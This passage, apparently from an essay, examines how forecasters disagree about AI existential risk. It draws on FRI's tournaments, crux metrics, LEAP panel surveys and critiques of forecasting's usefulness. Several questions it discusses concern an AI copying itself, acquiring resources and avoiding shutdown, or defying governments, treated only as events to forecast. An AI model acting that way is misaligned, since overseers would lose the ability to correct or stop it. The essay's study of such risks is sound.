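H measures uncertainty, and is zero when someone is sure and highest at 50%. The formula takes a person's present uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty they expect to have once C resolves. Because it uses logarithms, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would in percentage points, which matters when half the participants' estimates are near zero.

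A crux can concern an alarming event and still have no value of information (VOI). In an example that the Forecasting Research Institute published with its data, a participant gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Their estimate of existential risk was 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the VOI was zero.

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people expect the answer to reduce their disagreement:

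VOD = D(now) − [w · D(if C) + (1 − w) · D(if not C)]

w is the chance of C, based on both people's forecasts. D is what each person would gain in log score (a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened) by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, the two gains add up to (a − b) times the difference between their log odds. A negative VOD means learning the answer would increase their disagreement.

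Suppose a skeptic and a concerned participant consider the same crux:

| | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 50% | |
| Risk now | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| Risk if it happens | 3% | 26% | 23 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.5% | 14% | 13.5 points |

The VOI is about 0.0017 for the skeptic and 0.0049 for the concerned participant. But the skeptic has much less uncertainty to remove, so the VOI is 6.9% of what the skeptic would learn from knowing U for certain, compared with 2.3% for the concerned participant.

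The expected gap after the crux resolves is 15.4 points using the skeptic's 20% chance that the crux happens, and 18.25 points using the concerned participant's 50%. If the crux happens, the gap in points widens, but the ratio between the forecasts falls from 20 to about 9. By the logarithmic measure, which accounts for both changes, the crux removes between 16% and 20% of the disagreement.

The project found nothing that good. One of its best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the skeptic and the concerned participant in the median pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

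The medians for some of the questions show why. Each figure is a separate median, so they needn't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
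| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages over 4% | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

A finding of dangerous abilities would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone would put their present estimate above 0.1%. So the measure will always make confident people look hard to persuade, even if a surprise would change their estimates a lot.

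Economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, had no value as a crux for the median person in either group. Both groups gave more weight to whether people they trusted would change their own minds. This may be sensible, since those people would presumably have a reason, but it leaves open what that reason would be.

There are several reasons not to treat 5% as a ceiling. Most of the forecasts took ten minutes, and nobody asked how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. The two sides may also have pictured different events. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned participant might imagine it defying governments, while a skeptic might imagine a technicality that meets the criteria. The conditional forecasts also have the same limitation as those about mask mandates. Someone who would worry more after governments regulated AI may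 think regulation helps, but that governments would regulate only in response to frightening events.

### Disagreement about timing and about evidence

The third explanation, that the groups expect different things in the long run, has more support. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

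The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. This is the most striking agreement in the study, but FRI had both lengthened the period and added milder outcomes, including a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. It is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from each change. Milder outcomes alone didn't produce it, since the skeptics still gave a 1% chance, and the concerned group 32%, to AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100. A forecast for the year 3000 is even harder to check than one for 2100.

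"Skeptic" may be a misleading label. Several skeptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Karger wondered afterwards whether FRI had been "focused on the wrong thing", since people whose estimates of a risk differ tenfold might still agree about what to do. The project didn't test whether they do, though that may be more useful to know in a policy debate than how far apart their estimates are.

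The last explanation was that the two sides differ in their general outlook. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

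Rosenberg and colleagues drew this mostly from what participants wrote and said, and it is the least tested of the four. If the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI, the difference is hardly one of general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests future research on whether the same contrast would appear in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse.

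### Whether uncheckable numbers help

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore figures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only a few ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a trusted model. Scientists can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such model exists for the progress and control of AI. The remaining way is to rely on personal judgment, but forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the XPT, the upper-quartile AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times the lower-quartile superforecaster's.

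Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not show whose judgment to trust about rare events, because exaggerating the probability of such events barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure that the other would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million questions under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

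Those numbers depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions, which makes the effect of luck much larger than the effect of skill. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out. By the same reasoning, about 80,000 questions would then be enough under the Brier score, or about 800 if all of them concerned events with true probabilities below 1%. A tournament of that size would be large but feasible. However, it would measure skill at forecasting rare events in general, so Narayanan and Kapoor's first point would still apply. Nobody knows whether skill at forecasting deaths from lightning, for example, carries over to AI.

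An experiment by FRI itself also supports their case. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When the team showed the same people the probabilities of some known rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. That figure isn't reliable either, because when the researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one left.

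Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on political grounds. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number with no method behind it is not a reason, however precise it looks. Ben Landau-Taylor made a related complaint the same year in the essay *Probability Is Not a Substitute for Reasoning*. He cited Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's own work on the conditions under which forecasts are useful, and argued that predictions about the arrival of human-level AI come nowhere near meeting them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends expressing the uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

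Karger's defense is that people already rely on forecasts when they argue about policy but don't state them. Someone who calls AI risk "high" may mean 2% or 40%. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15% as an optimist's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Once people state numbers for a carefully defined event, they can at least see where they differ. Karger compares the XPT to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have tracked for decades.

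This is a convincing defense of using numbers in debate. Without them, the skeptics and the concerned group could have argued for years without noticing that they agreed about powerful AI arriving this century but disagreed by 405 years about when it would take over. The public's answers suggest that some gaps may come from how people handle small probabilities, but this is unlikely to explain all the gaps between the XPT groups, since they agreed about asteroids.

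It is a much weaker defense of putting the numbers into a cost-benefit calculation, and Karger doesn't really offer it as one. He advises policymakers to try both groups' estimates and see whether the decision changes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The hard cases are policies that look worthwhile if the risk is 3% and wasteful if it is 0.38%. Karger can recommend only more caution about the conclusion in these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject restrictions on AI development because they believe whoever wants to limit freedom must prove the danger. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts, which means only that the risk is unknown, not that it is low.

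## What the resolved questions showed, and the dispute over usefulness

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the participants' results, which were poor on AI. The tournament asked how well AI would score on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). It also asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

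| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, so the results may amount to one piece of evidence, and each result alone favors the experts by only a factor of two to four.

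By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

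Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

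### Why track records don't settle the argument about 2100

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, so it divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Even the most accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about the long-run risks.

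Skill may still matter for long-run forecasts. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which pulls correlations toward zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2. A longer record might reveal a pattern, but using it would still require assuming that people who are good at three-year questions are also good at 78-year ones.

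In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the dispute was mostly about how soon AI would displace humans and whether that would be catastrophic. Test scores are some evidence about the timing but very little about whether the result would be catastrophic, so the experts' greater accuracy on the AI questions is only limited support for their greater worry about AI.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

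### What repeated questions show about changing minds

In June 2025 FRI began LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, whom FRI surveys alongside superforecasters and the public. Narayanan, the critic of extinction probabilities, is a co-author. The experts disagreed widely, but as a group they mostly agreed with the superforecasters, who expected slightly less progress.

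Repeating a question can show whether people change their minds. The first survey asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. FRI asked again in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These are the average expected levels:

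| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The XPT's months of argument had not moved superforecasters toward the experts. Nobody in LEAP was trying to persuade anyone, so the most likely cause of the narrower gap is nine months of news about AI. Scoring probably had little to do with it, because FRI had told panelists that it would never resolve this question and offered prizes only for thoughtful explanations.

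Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. Some of these changes may have occurred because people read a vague question differently the second time.

Forecasters in the same survey still seemed to be underestimating AI. They were asked for the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

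In June 2026 superforecasters seemed more worried about AI than experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Comparing these figures with those from the XPT doesn't show that superforecasters have become more worried, because the two sets of forecasts cover different outcomes. A major harm event means at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, whereas a catastrophe in the XPT meant the death of a tenth of humanity. The participants also differ. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, while the XPT's highest estimates of AI risk came from AI specialists.

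LEAP did ask about an AI catastrophe on the XPT's scale, but the forecasts were conditional. The median expert gave a 2% chance of one by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% with no such condition. Readers can't tell whether the two panels disagree without knowing how likely LEAP's experts think each scenario is.

That survey also included a rigorously defined question that didn't cover a relevant event. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

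### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's question about mathematics shows that a forecaster's score can measure something far from what people wanted to know. In August and September 2025, FRI asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance of this by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

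About a year later, AI had produced proofs for two of them. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that Claude, the company's AI model, had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open for more than 160 years (The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle*, 2026).

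Neither proof has settled LEAP's question. A "Yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who testify that AI helped them substantially, have found a solution. Without such reports, the answer is "No". To decide whether the help was substantial, FRI would ask five specialists if the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute won't consider a solution until a recognized outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

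Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, had noticed the two-year rule. He explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a "Yes" by the end of 2027 would need a solution published by the end of 2025. So he gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030, about twice the median. Even 2030 could be too soon, since the one earlier solution was published more than seven years before the award.

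The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance", but says that rigorous human understanding of the proof is still to come. It also defends the institute's "unhurried" evaluation of solutions. If FRI waits for a formal verdict, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "No". Someone who said 2% would then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, while someone who foresaw both proofs and said 90% would get a very poor 0.81. FRI could arguably accept less than a formal verdict, because its criteria require reports of a solution and don't mention an award.

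The panelists' written reasons are more informative here than their numbers. Some gave low forecasts because of the Clay Institute's rules, and they may well be right. Others thought that the current approach to AI couldn't produce the original ideas these problems demand. The proofs are strong evidence against that view, but forecasters who held it may score just as well as those who relied on the rules. The question was therefore a poor way to find out how good AI would soon be at mathematics.

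### A share of the panel reported as a probability

Murphy and colleagues misreported the answers to another LEAP question. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and used it to show that experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

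In November 2025 readers pointed out that a share of a panel is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to say so if it doesn't. If squared error determines her score, her best answer is the average share she expects:

answer = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Two people with quite different views can then give the same answer:

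| | First panelist | Second panelist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 20% | 10% |
| Share saying "rapid" if it happens | 90% | 80% |
| Share saying "rapid" if it doesn't | 10% | 20% |
| Best answer | 18% + 8% = 26% | 8% + 18% = 26% |

The first panelist thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the second does, but nobody could tell that from their answers. The reported 23% implies a probability of rapid progress of about 16% under the first panelist's assumptions about the panel and 5% under the second's. It implies 23% only if a panelist expected the panel to be unanimous and right, or if the panelist's two errors canceled out. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress anyway, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing, so the average mixes answers to two different questions.

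FRI corrected the wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a question about the panel's answers can still be scored. Karger added that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what that panelist expects colleagues to conclude, and that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings.

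These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but they don't explain why FRI didn't also ask for each person's own probability. That question could not have been scored objectively, but it was the one readers cared about. FRI asked unscored questions elsewhere, including the one about AI's importance by 2040.

The wording of the scenarios was another problem. Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as a plateau near current abilities, but it included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. A panelist who expected much less progress than that still had to choose it as the closest match.

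The company Good Judgment made a similar complaint about a later survey on AI's own forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objected that FRI's short summary gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but most people in a policy debate will read short summaries rather than full reports.

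### Whether anyone uses the forecasts

In 2026, the post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* started an argument over whether forecasting was worth the money. Marcus, who wrote it, had once been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold. He estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Other causes they supported had gotten hens out of cages and saved children from malaria, but he could find hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

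Marcus thought the money had gone to a tool with no clear use. He argued that if forecasts were useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions instead of paying for more platforms and software. He suspected that forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture. Correcting a probability from 57% to 53% feels productive even when nobody will act on the forecast.

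Some of this criticism is aimed at prediction markets, where people bet on basketball and the price of bitcoin, and has little bearing on tournaments. The spending figures are also rough. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions Marcus attributed to it, and he agreed to correct the post. But his main complaint applies fully to tournaments, whose supporters had promised better policy debate since 2014.

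Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and lead author of its study of disagreement about AI risk, replied at length, first declaring his interest. He said FRI's work had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and that it had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details were confidential. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" and that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress had underwhelmed him. FRI was still trying to identify which AI forecasters people should trust.

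The examples offered in the discussion differ in how far an outsider can check them:

| Example | Who offered it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' safeguard policies and US national security decisions | Rosenberg | Almost nothing, since the details are confidential |
| Advice to a UK minister's team on a central policy | Swift Centre | Nothing without the name of the minister or the policy |
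| Citations in the International AI Safety Report and by the research organization RAND | Rosenberg | That the citations exist, but not that they changed a decision |
| A call for proposals on better AI benchmarks | Rosenberg | The published call, which he says cites the XPT |
| Less optimism about lab-grown meat among animal welfare donors | A commenter | The forecasts, though another commenter doubted that they had moved donors in the right direction |

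The call for proposals is the best of these examples because it was a specific decision by a known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The XPT forecasts had implied that AI would soon reach the top of most existing tests, and that progress on those tests wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg says the foundation told FRI that these implications played a part in its decision to pay for better tests. The forecasts were too low, but they were still useful here because even cautious forecasters could see that the tests would soon be too easy.

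However, Coefficient Giving is also one of FRI's main funders, and it was deciding what research to support. Influencing that decision is very different from persuading a government to change its policy. The foundation has since closed its forecasting fund, which gave out $15.9 million in 2025, although other parts of the foundation can still make forecasting grants.

A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, offered a different defense. He had investigated a grant for a forecasting program at a security think tank, and almost everyone he spoke to saw accurate forecasts as something of a by-product. They valued having to write clear questions, bring disagreements into the open and break their reasoning into steps. He doubted that more work on making forecasts precise was worthwhile.

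This bears more directly on the 2014 hope for better debate than Brier scores do, but it rests on the impressions of people who like the practice. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know what a minister or an AI company would have done anyway. One researcher in the discussion was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions.
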